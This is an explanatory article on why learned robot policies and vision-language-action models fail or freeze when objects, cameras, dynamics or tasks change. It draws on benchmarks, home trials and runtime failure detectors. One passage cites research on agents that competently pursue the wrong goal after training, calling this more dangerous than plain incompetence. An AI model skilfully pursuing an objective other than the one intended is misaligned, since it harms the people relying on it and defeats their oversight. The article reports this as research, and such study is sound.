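# Why robots trained for one objective get stuck when the problem changes

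## What a robot is trained to do, and what can change afterwards

A robot learns a task under particular conditions, including the objects it handles, the position of its camera and the definition of success. If one of these changes, a robot that worked almost every time may stop, repeat a move that has just failed, or continue smoothly toward a result that nobody wants any more. Roboticists call the difference between the conditions of training and those of use *distribution shift*, and they call success in conditions that were not in the training data *generalisation*.

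A robot may get stuck when the problem changes because engineers trained it to maximise one score, or because it practised in a narrow range of situations. The usual explanation is that the robot has nothing to fall back on when the score no longer fits. This is at least partly right for some robots, but many current robots learn by copying people, never receive a score, and still get stuck.

### Arms that replay stored positions

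The problem is older than robot learning. *Robot Programming* (Lozano-Perez, 1983) describes the earliest and most widespread way of programming an industrial arm. A worker moves the arm to each position it will need, and the controller records the joint positions there. At some of these points the worker adds a signal, such as one that closes the gripper or starts a welding gun. The finished program is a list of joint positions and signals that the arm follows in order, with no loops, conditions or calculations.

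If a part lies two centimetres to the left of where it was when the robot was taught, the gripper closes without picking it up. The arm still lifts, moves to the next station, opens the gripper and returns to repeat the sequence, because no step in its list of instructions depends on whether the gripper is holding anything.

Factories mostly deal with this by removing the variation. Feeders deliver every part to a known place, and special-purpose devices absorb the small errors that remain. Lozano-Perez wrote that this approach requires heavy investment in design and equipment for each new application and leaves a negligible ability to respond when the product changes. Two decades later, Sprovieri (2004), in *Vision Systems Help Robots Find, Assemble Parts*, called it a truism that a robot is only as good as the fixture holding the parts. Manufacturers still had to choose between a more precise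 fixture, which costs more and makes the line less flexible, and a camera to guide the arm. Cameras are now common, but setup still takes work. The American Welding Society's *Physical AI Enables Adaptive Welding Automation* (2026) describes deployments that often take weeks, with engineers touching up the arm's path point by point.

Sensors let a program react, but only in ways that somebody planned beforehand. In Lozano-Perez's example, two arms assemble a pump, and after each grasp the program compares the gap between the fingers with the expected gap and signals an error if it is wrong. Checks like this made up most of the statements in many robot programs of the time, and a person had to anticipate every one. With learning, the robot gets its rule from data, which is meant to spare people from listing the contingencies. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, a 2025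 survey, describes a general trade-off: methods without learning behave predictably in well-defined settings, while learned methods adapt better to complex or uncertain surroundings.

### The learned policy, and what "optimal" covers

A trained robot acts according to a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The standard mathematical description, a Markov decision process, divides time into short steps. At step t the world is in some *state* sₜ, which includes the positions of objects and of the robot's joints. The policy outputs an *action* aₜ, such as a speed for each joint. The world then moves to a new state according to its *dynamics*, the way the robot and its surroundings respond to an action, which depends on mass, friction, delay and wear. A *reward function*, a formula written by a person, assigns the result a number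 rₜ. A physical robot never receives the whole state. It has only camera images and joint readings, which do not include, for example, the weight of a closed box.

Take a kitchen arm whose job is to put a mug on a shelf. Its designer measured the shelf once and stored the position as a point g in the room. The reward function pays 1 for every step at which the mug is within five centimetres of g, and 0 for every other step. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

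J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ]

E is the average over the starting positions and chance events of training. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. With γ = 0.99, an arm that brings the mug to g at step 50 and leaves it there earns 0.99⁵⁰ / (1 − 0.99), or about 60.5. If it arrives at step 100, it earns about 36.6. Arriving sooner therefore earns more, even though the designer did not specify speed as a goal.

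*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an *optimal* policy as one that attains the highest expected return in the given decision process. That process has its own starting states, dynamics and reward, and the policy is optimal with respect to those.

Suppose that during training the mug always stood on the same spot on the counter. One policy locates the mug in the camera image and reaches for it, while another ignores the image and reaches for the usual spot. Both earn the same optimal return on every training run, so J does not favour either. If someone then moves the mug two centimetres, the second policy still reaches for the old spot and does no better than the taught arm of 1983.

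Kirk and colleagues complained that much reinforcement learning research had tested policies in the same environment they were trained in. When researchers did alter the environment slightly, policies did badly, and often a new random seed for the starting set-up was enough to make them fail. A common measure of this problem is the *generalisation gap*, the average return in training conditions minus the average return in test conditions. A poor policy can also have a small gap, since an arm that moves at random in both conditions has a gap of zero.

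### Training by reward and training by copying

There are two main ways to train a policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts toward the actions that led to more reward. The mug arm would make a very large number of attempts, probably in a simulator first. It would learn from a *proxy reward*, a written formula that stands in for what the designer wants, which is presumably unbroken mugs where people can find them.

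The alternative is imitation, which *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, describes as acquiring skills by observing or emulating an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*. A person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records the images and movements, and training adjusts the network until its output matches what the person did in each recorded situation. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that fifty demonstrations can be enough for a skill that requires fine two-handed movements.

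That procedure uses no reward, but it is still an optimisation. Training minimises the mismatch with the recordings and does not measure whether the mug reaches the shelf. It also does not test what the network outputs in situations that no demonstrator encountered. The robot's *training distribution* is the range of scenes, objects, physics and tasks it met in training, and how often it met each. A cloned policy depends on this distribution at least as heavily as one trained by reward does.

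Until recently, either method produced a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is an attempt to avoid this. It starts as a large network trained on images and text from the web, which is then trained further to output robot movements. It takes in camera images, a written instruction and usually the joint readings, and typically outputs a short sequence of future actions. The further training uses large amounts of data, mostly demonstrations. One well-known model, π₀, was trained on about 10,000 hours of them.

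Reward can be added after the initial training. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, and estimates how much better than expected each action turned out. The robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, RECAP more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures. A current robot's behaviour may therefore come from copying, reward, or a mixture of the two that is hard to separate.

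In one recent comparison, broader training data went with more success in unfamiliar homes, though the robots still often failed. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the Californian company Figure tested its humanoid robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour.

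### Three kinds of change

Once the mug arm is trained and installed, the changes it can face fall into three groups, according to which part of the decision process they alter.

| Kind of change | In the kitchen | What differs | Does the old reward still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot sees, and where things are | Someone knocks the camera; the mug stands at the far end of the counter | Observations or starting state | Yes |
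| Dynamics | The mug is heavier; a joint has worn | How the world responds to an action | Yes |
| The task | The shelf has moved but g has not; the owner now wants the mug washed | What counts as success | No |

When the camera is knocked or the mug is moved, the reward still favors the right outcome. A policy that would do the job may well exist, but the arm has not learned it. The exception in practice is a system that measures the reward through the same camera. Knocking that camera shifts the measured position of the mug, so the reward becomes wrong as well as the policy.

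A change in dynamics may not be visible in the image. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes in an object's mass and friction as hidden, because they alter the movement needed to succeed without altering the image. The reward remains valid here too, although the highest possible return may drop, since a heavy mug can take longer to carry.

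The moved shelf is different. The arm is still rewarded for putting the mug at g, but g is now a point in mid-air. Further training on that reward would only make the arm more reliable at delivering mugs to where the shelf used to be. If the designer had written the reward as the distance from the mug to the shelf, wherever the shelf is, moving the shelf would have changed only where things are, and the old reward would still have worked. So the group a change belongs to depends partly on how the designer wrote the reward formula.

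The reward for shelving mugs was right yesterday, but today the owner wants them washed, and no improvement to the shelving reward would have covered that. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy can solve every version of the problem. The mug arm has no input for such an indication. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives a written instruction, which helps to the extent that the network has learned to connect new instructions with suitable movements.

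Researchers have tested these groups unevenly. Of the 55 test environments in the 2021 survey, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varied only the reward. Researchers vary the state and observations more often partly because rearranging objects or recolouring a scene in a simulator is easier than building adjustable physics or deciding how to specify a new goal to a policy.

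A cloned mug arm has no reward that could go out of date, but its demonstrations can. Fifty recordings of mugs travelling to the old shelf are as obsolete as g. The other two kinds of change also hurt cloned policies. Gao and colleagues took three VLAs trained by imitation and gave them 10 or 50 demonstrations of each of four simple tasks at a toy sink, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They then tested the models on a physical arm with 55 altered versions of the tasks. The models struggled with most types of change. Changes that affected only the picture generally did less harm than those that required new movements, although moving the camera was an exception. The study used only one sink and five trials per condition, but these policies were trained without a reward function, so the reward can't fully explain why robots get stuck when the problem changes.

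### What counts as stuck

Getting stuck is one way to fail a task. A robot is *stuck* when it neither finishes the task nor changes its approach. It may freeze, repeat a failed move, or halt and wait for help. Gao and colleagues ended a trial when the robot succeeded, when it reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state, or after 100 time steps. Their success rates therefore count both an arm frozen above the sink and an arm that has wrecked the scene as failures, without distinguishing them.

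By that definition the mug arm is stuck when it repeatedly closes its gripper where the mug used to stand, but not when it carries the mug to g and lets go above the bare floor, which is what its training rewarded. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction in experiments with video-game agents, counting runs in which an agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it skilfully reached the wrong goal. The paper considers the second failure potentially more dangerous, because incompetence causes accidents at worst, whereas a capable agent can use its skill to pursue the wrong goal. An arm that halts and calls for help also counts as stuck, though anyone who cares about the mug would prefer it to an arm that drops the mug on the floor.

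## How the failures look on physical robots

A success rate does not distinguish an arm that froze from one that wrecked the scene. Two evaluations from 2025 provide more detail. Researchers replayed recordings of failed trials in one, and the robots' operators wrote down what they saw in the other. All the policies tested learned from demonstrations, with no reward function.

### Missing by a centimetre

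*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compared four policies on a two-armed robot with simple grippers. The robot worked at a one-metre-square bench, with one camera overhead and one on each wrist. It had four household jobs: wipe a dish with a sponge, take the lid off a pot and put a sponge inside, unzip a laptop bag, and fold a pair of shorts twice. People steered the arms to record 100 demonstrations of each of the first three jobs and 200 of the folding.

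One of the policies, ACT, is a small network that learns a single task from scratch in about two hours of computing. It receives images and joint readings but no written instructions. The other three, π₀, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, are vision-language-action models that had already been trained on large collections of robot demonstrations. The researchers *fine-tuned* them, meaning they trained them further on the new recordings.

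Each policy then faced three conditions. The objects were either where the demonstrations had them, or in random positions, or in random positions and also unfamiliar, such as a toy doughnut in place of the sponge. The plan was 50 trials per job in each condition, and a trial ended at success, at a time limit or at a safety stop. These are the average success rates over the four jobs:

| Policy | Familiar objects, usual places | Familiar objects, random places | New objects, random places |
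|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

Some of the percentages behind these averages, such as 87% for π₀ on the dish, cannot come from exactly 50 trials, so small differences deserve little weight. ACT's drop is too large for this to matter. It cleaned the dish in 86% of trials under the usual conditions, 36% when the objects had moved, and 12% with a new dish, even though the demonstrators had varied the starting positions. On the same task, π₀ succeeded in 87%, 85% and 81% of trials, respectively, but its successful runs took an average of 34 seconds with new dishes, compared with 15 under the usual conditions.

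π₀'s broad earlier training probably explains part of this, but OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B also had broad earlier training, and they seldom succeeded even when nothing had changed. The comparison was also uneven, because π₀ and ACT each trained on one job at a time, while the other two models trained on all the jobs together.

When the objects moved, the grippers of the weaker models, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, still went to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but then missed. In the sponge task, the error was often less than a centimetre. On the laptop bag, a gripper pinched the fabric beside the zipper tab or closed in the air above the bag. An observer sees a competent reach followed by an empty gripper, because the policy finds the object but fails to make the last small correction.

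Zhang and colleagues also labelled 180 failures, from the physical robot and a simulated arm combined, by the earliest error that led to each. Faulty grasps accounted for 32%. Another 18% were release errors, for example when the gripper opened too soon and the sponge landed on the rim of the pot. In 15% the movement gradually drifted away from what the task needed, and in 10% the robot did something other than what the instruction asked. The researchers traced the remaining quarter to problems inside the model, such as misjudged depth. In one of the instruction errors, the robot was told to put the sponge in the pot but fluently carried out the dish-wiping routine instead, so it was not stuck.

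These labels record where a failure began but not what the robot did next, which determines whether it is stuck. The label "faulty grasp" could apply to an arm that misses the sponge and freezes, one that closes on the same empty spot five times, or one that continues to the pot with an empty gripper.

When conditions differed from training, ACT made unsteady attempts to grasp again. In the folding job, one robot's first fold did not quite halve the shorts. Part of the cloth was then no longer visible to the cameras, and the robot's later movements drifted away from the cloth. A robot can continue like this with the remaining steps of a task after the results of earlier steps no longer hold.

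More demonstrations helped only one of the four policies fold the shorts. With 100 demonstrations, none of them completed a single fold to the required standard. With 200, π₀ succeeded in 52% of trials under the usual conditions, while the other three remained at 0%.

The wording of an instruction can also disrupt a movement that the robot otherwise performs. In the simulated tests, π₀ picked up a blue cube in about 75% of trials when told only to pick it up, but in about 35% when told to put it on the red cube, even though both tasks start with the same movement.

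### Freezing, repeating and stopping early

The second evaluation, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly what happens after the first mistake. It took place at seven universities with the same model of robot arm. An evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then scored each run's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better run and explained the choice in writing.

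Evaluators made 612 such comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies in the pool on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs.

The evaluators' written comments describe behaviour that the progress scores don't capture. In one trial the instruction was to push a cup, but both policies picked it up and set it down instead. One arm then returned to its starting pose, while the other kept grabbing the cup. Both received the same progress score. In another trial an arm hesitated before a long movement and then completed it quickly. Another arm, on its way to close a drawer, moved toward some plastic food before coming back. One policy succeeded after several attempts, and the evaluator attributed its success to chance. The evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores in 11% of comparisons.

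Robots froze mostly when using tools or handling soft materials. When asked to wipe, scoop, fold or drape, they often made part of the movement and stopped, or did not move at all. They did much better at picking up a rigid object and putting it in a container, and changes of viewpoint, lighting and background did comparatively little harm. One policy, PG-Bin-DROID, was frequently inactive on almost every kind of task. It sorts movements into a fixed set of coarse steps, and other policies in the pool that learned from the same demonstrations with finer encodings did better. At least some freezing therefore comes from how a network represents movement, rather than from the reward or the variety of the data.

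The strongest policy, π₀-FAST-DROID, had most of the same troubles. Its report lists these, among others:

- It froze after a single failed attempt, and the rest of the trial passed without movement.
- It stopped too early, for instance after taking one item out of a container that held several.
- It carried an object to the right place and never opened the gripper, so the object hung above its target until time ran out.
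- It nudged a tool again and again without getting a firm hold.
- It could not keep an eraser against the board it was supposed to wipe.

Told to do "absolutely nothing", it moved.

OpenAI's o3, a language model, wrote that report from the evaluators' notes, and the report is not entirely consistent. It also describes the same policy as rarely idling and often trying again after a missed grasp, as when it got a toy pineapple into its bowl on the second attempt. Both descriptions can be true over 612 runs. Atreya and colleagues checked the report's comparisons between policies against the actual win rates, and most of them held up, but that check did not measure how often a robot stalls. The behaviours are real, but their frequency is unknown because nobody counted the freezes.

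RoboArena's designers acknowledge another limit. Evaluators changed the scene, objects, camera and task all at once, so it is impossible to tell which change made an arm freeze. Other benchmarks, many of them in simulators, change one condition at a time to isolate the cause. But RoboArena's variety is also useful. In the researchers' comparison, a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks was clearly worse than RoboArena at predicting which policies did best across all the scenes.

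### Robots that stop and wait for a person

A robot arm that freezes over a laboratory bench wastes a few minutes. Freezing can be more of a nuisance elsewhere, and some of the best-known public examples do not involve learning.

At the June 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, humanoid robots faced eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. Three teams completed all eight. Many robots stood motionless for long stretches while remote operators planned the next movement, and several fell over, in some cases after an operator's mistake. Engineers had designed most of the robots' movement control by hand, and people chose much of what the robots did, so neither a reward function nor a narrow set of demonstrations explains the pauses.

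On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. The cars may never have learned what to do at a dark traffic light.

Waymo gave a different account. It said its software treats a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. However, a car sometimes requests confirmation of its reading from a remote worker before it proceeds. The power cut caused a surge of these requests that created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would revise the step and give the cars information about power cuts so that they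 could proceed more decisively.

This is the company's own explanation, and outsiders would need its logs to confirm it. If it is right, the cars had a suitable behaviour available but got stuck because there were too few people to approve it. Asking for help is sensible when one car is uncertain, but it works less well when the same event makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once, because the number of staff who can respond is limited.

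### How far robots get in unfamiliar homes

Homes have no such staff, and their owners would rather not do that work. Homes also differ in their furniture, their lighting and the objects lying about. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, and gives cleaning a home as the example.

The company tested its π0.5 model on wheeled, two-armed robots in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, collected clothes from the floor and tidied beds. Part of the training data came from mobile robots in about 100 homes, and the rest came from other kinds of robot, the web and people giving spoken guidance. In a separate experiment, performance in new places rose with the number of training homes, and at about 100 homes it came close to that of a model trained in the test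 location.

The robots still failed in recognisable ways. Some could not open drawers with unfamiliar handles. A robot's arm could block its camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. Sometimes a robot putting things away opened and closed the same drawer several times.

In an interview with Béchard for *Scientific American*, an observer outside the company called Physical Intelligence's results "incredibly impressive" but warned that a different table, different lighting and a different sock might make the robot fail. The observer had recently cut a forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, and said that each further step toward generalisation seems to need about ten times as much data.

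Salvador reported the overall result of the larger test, Figure's trial in 30 homes. Adcock (2026), the company's founder, announced in September that the robots were working in rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area "without any new training". The phrase is accurate, but readers can easily take it to mean more than it does.

PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's work, describes robots doing chores in homes that were new to them. The test was *zero-shot*, meaning that the robots got no further training for whatever was new, which here was the homes and the toys, towels and bedding in them. The robots had already been trained on the chores, so the test did not show that a robot could work out how to make a bed without first learning that chore. Figure started from one network, Helix 2.5, which had first trained on recordings of human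 behaviour. The company then made three policies from it, one per chore, using recordings of that chore from other places.

The company's staff set aside the test objects beforehand, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the chore recordings, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The homes kept their own sofas, beds and folding surfaces. The evaluation was blind.

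Each chore had 140 trials, and each policy stayed fixed from the first home to the last. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the results by chore:

| Chore | What counted as success | Completed (of 140) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet the right way round and flat over the bed | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 | 62% |
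| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 | 40% |

The total is 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. No trial received partial credit, so a robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed, as did one that ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety.

Such strict scoring makes the chores hard to compare. If the robot's success with each toy were independent of the others, a 40% chance of clearing all 14 toys would correspond to about 94% per toy, since 0.937¹⁴ is about 0.40. Similarly, 62% for four towels would correspond to about 89% per towel. The robot may therefore have handled each object most reliably in the chore with the worst result. Real failures are not independent, because one toy under a sofa can use up all the time, but small error rates still add up quickly over a long chore.

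The version that skipped the training on human behaviour completed only 9% of trials, a sixth of the other version's success rate. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, says that the two versions had the same architecture, chore recordings and training settings. Both learned by imitation, so a difference in reward can't explain the gap, but broader experience could.

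This experience was very broad. Figure pays people to film everyday activities, and 爱范儿 reports more than 16 million uploaded videos from 108 countries. Every 1,000 hours of video include 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 settings. None of the three test chores made up more than 1.90% of the data, but the network may still have been trained on videos of people folding towels before it was given any recordings made for that purpose.

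Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had to be trained on data recorded in the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in homes it had not been trained in, with half as much chore data.

Helix 2.5 also recovered from some of its mistakes. After a poor grasp or fold, the robot might step back, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed, which a stuck robot fails to do. It is hard to tell how often this worked, because the 183 failed trials include timeouts, safety interventions and incomplete chores, and the overall rate does not separate robots that got stuck from those that ran out of time.

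Two competitors responded publicly within days. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot fails nearly half the time and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon who now develops humanoid systems, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but took that rate as proof that imitation learning does not generalise. On this view, a system must work every time in a new place to count as generalising.

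Zhao's objection seems the better one. Completing 237 chores in unfamiliar homes shows a good deal of generalisation in the usual research sense. Ensslen's definition also requires perfect reliability, which hardly any robot would achieve even in its own laboratory. But the distinction makes little difference to an owner who has to check whether the bed is made.

Zhao also has a product to sell. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) argues that the field should measure how performance holds up as conditions change, and Sunday reports that its ACT-2 model folded clothes in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). As 极客公园 notes, each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's towel trials required four towels in a row. Figure's success rate per towel, roughly estimated at 89%, is still well below 99.1%, but the garments and test conditions also differed. Zhao was also one of the main developers of ACT, the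 small policy that did badly with unfamiliar objects in the two-armed comparison.

Journalists raised more practical doubts. The reviewer for 极客公园 thought the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. The one for 爱范儿 was disappointed by the demonstration of only three chores and wondered how the robot would handle Lego on the carpet and charging cables in the sofa. The robot would be much less useful if people had to tidy up before it arrived.

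Figure presents the trials, according to 腾讯科技, as first evidence that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new places. It does not claim in its write-up to have solved general-purpose humanoids. The company's answer to the 44% is more data. It trained networks on four amounts of human video, each double the one before, and found that the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly as the amount grew. Using the results from the three smaller amounts, it forecast the result for the largest almost exactly.

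However, that forecast is for prediction error, and a policy can match recorded movements slightly better on average and still miss the towel. Nobody has published a similar curve for completed chores. The comparison there has only two points, one without the human recordings and one with all of them. More data would probably help, but the results do not show how much a robot would need to reach 90%, or whether this approach can reach 90% at all.

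### Noticing a failure while it happens

If a robot fails two times in five, it would help to know which attempts will fail. Several research groups have built detectors that monitor a policy as it runs and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing, so that the robot can stop or call someone before it does damage. The detectors differ mainly in the signal they use.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer et al., 2025) describes FIPER, which combines two signals to predict failures. It is for policies that choose their next few movements by random sampling, so the same camera image can lead to somewhat different plans. The first signal measures how unfamiliar the current view is. A small network is trained to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network on familiar views, and its error is large on views unlike those it was trained on. The second signal measures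 how much the sampled plans differ from one another.

Neither signal is enough alone. A new tablecloth makes the view unfamiliar without making the task harder, and plans may disagree just because a cup can be approached from the left or the right. FIPER therefore raises an alarm only when both signals stay high over a short period. It sets its thresholds from a small number of successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. A statistical method called conformal prediction limits how often a normal run triggers a false alarm. In five simulated and physical environments, FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than previous detectors.

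A stuck robot may not look uncertain. An arm that closes on the same empty spot for the tenth time may produce nearly identical plans each time, leaving no disagreement between plans to measure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia et al., 2024) addresses this case with Sentinel, a system that combines two detectors. The first catches erratic movement by checking whether each new plan is consistent with the one before. The second catches consistent movement that achieves nothing, using a general vision-language model to assess from images of the run whether the task is progressing. Together, the two found 18% more failures than either did alone.

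A third approach predicts failure from the policy's internal activity. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, converts the internal activity of a vision-language-action model into a single score for how likely the run is to fail. The detector learns from successful and failed runs on some tasks and can then score runs on tasks it wasn't trained on. Its drawback is that someone has to collect failed runs to train it.

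With any of these detectors, the user has to choose a threshold for the alarm. A low threshold catches more failures but also halts robots that would have finished by themselves. When a single laboratory arm raises a false alarm, someone only has to walk over and check it, but in a fleet each false alarm adds to a queue of requests for human help. A similar queue left Waymo's cars waiting at traffic lights.

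## Which changes break a policy, and which cues it relied on

RoboArena could not show which change had made an arm freeze, but tests that change one thing at a time can. If a policy still works with a new tablecloth but fails when the bowl is moved, it probably relied on the bowl's position and not on the tablecloth. Repeating the test with other factors gives a rough list of the cues the policy learned to use.

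Most of these tests run in simulators, which can tilt a camera by exactly five degrees and repeat the trial thousands of times. Many build on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, usually run as four suites of ten tasks. Vision-language-action models often complete more than 90% of these tasks, but they are tested on the same tasks they were trained on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects and background are identical in training and testing, and that the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to see.

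### Seven changes, one at a time

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered seven things separately: the layout of the objects, the fixed camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and the noise in the image. They tested ten publicly available models and variants. These are the success rates in percent, rounded:

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
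|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77 | 1 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 19 | 32 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 77 | 77 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95 | 17 | 44 | 73 | 68 | 93 | 51 | 72 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 98 | 58 | 31 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 76 | 73 |
| π₀ | 94 | 16 | 7 | 61 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 70 |
| π₀-FAST | 86 | 66 | 25 | 63 | 73 | 68 | 76 | 70 |
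| Nora | 88 | 4 | 41 | 67 | 31 | 51 | 18 | 64 |
| WorldVLA | 79 | 0 | 30 | 44 | 29 | 15 | 12 | 39 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 72 | 59 | 80 | 25 | 34 |
| RIPT-VLA | 98 | 58 | 37 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 74 | 77 |

Averaged over the ten, success falls from 91% to 28% when the camera changes and to 31% when the arm starts in a different pose. Fei and colleagues describe this as a drop from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Some changes are modest, such as tilting the camera by two degrees, but others double the camera's distance from the scene or move it far round to one side.

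The failures from a new starting pose are more surprising. π₀'s success rate drops from 94% to 7% when the arm starts with its joints bent differently, even though the objects and the instruction stay the same. The policy seems to have learned a movement from the usual starting pose rather than how to reach the object from wherever the arm is.

A wrist camera helps a lot when the fixed camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of trials with a wrist camera and 17% without one, probably because the close-up view of the gripper and the object stays much the same. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when the researchers blacked out the fixed camera.

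RIPT-VLA's training included a stage of reinforcement learning, while OpenVLA-OFT learned by imitation. Their success rates are within three percentage points of each other in every column, so adding a reward neither caused nor fixed the fragility in this case.

Fei and colleagues also split the layout changes into two types. Adding objects to the table did little harm to five of the models' performance, but moving the target object harmed it a lot. These models had learned to ignore clutter but still relied on the target being in its usual place.

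Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven changes. To test whether this was because the models understand language well, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success hardly changed on the suite that involves picking up different objects, and fell sharply only on the suite of long tasks. They then named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

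### Memorised movements

Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenVLA, π₀ and π0.5 using a separate set of changes. In one task the arm had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. Given the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", it still picked up the salad dressing.

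Moving the target more than 0.2 simulator distance units reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π₀ to zero, and π0.5's fell to zero beyond about 0.4. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed consistently when one instruction combined the two tasks.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorise action sequences and layouts. The behaviour is consistent with this, but the memorisation is a result of this training rather than a fixed limit of the networks. In the two-armed comparison by Zhang, Qi and Zheng, the demonstrators had varied the starting positions, and π₀ kept most of its success when familiar objects moved.

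Not all models ignore language. *LIBERO-PRO* also describes severe sensitivity to small paraphrases, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to nonsense instructions. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found both sensitivity and indifference to instructions in one experiment. They trained two models, π0.5 and ACT with an added language input, on 100 demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks, then tested 19 kinds of change. Changing the instruction in any way barely affected ACT's success, so ACT was probably ignoring it. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its successes when the instruction was paraphrased, 72% when it was blank and 91% when it consisted of random English words.

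π0.5 lost much less than ACT when the scene's appearance changed: about 8 percentage points against 29 on the one-armed tasks. But ACT did better than π0.5 when nothing changed, by 29% to 21% on the one-armed tasks and 45% to 13% on the two-armed ones. Morgan and colleagues suggest that ACT is the better specialist and π0.5 the better generalist, though they add that π0.5 may simply have needed more demonstrations.

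They also repeated five of the tasks on a physical arm with ACT. The simulator predicted absolute success rates only roughly, but it better predicted the share of success that remained after each change, with an average error of about 12 percentage points. The simulated results are therefore a reasonable guide to which changes lower success, at least for ACT.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models score higher on the same benchmark. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites overall LIBERO-Plus scores of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for a newer model, VLANeXt. The best of the ten earlier models scored 69.6%. In Higham and colleagues' own runs, π0.5 succeeded from altered starting poses in about 80% of trials, averaged over the four suites, whereas the best earlier model succeeded in about half.

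Moving the camera still lowers scores sharply. On the long tasks, it cut π0.5's score from 95% to 49% and VLANeXt's from 88% to 47%. VLANeXt's score may also overstate its robustness to changes that LIBERO-Plus leaves out, because its developers tried many designs and kept the one that did best on that benchmark.

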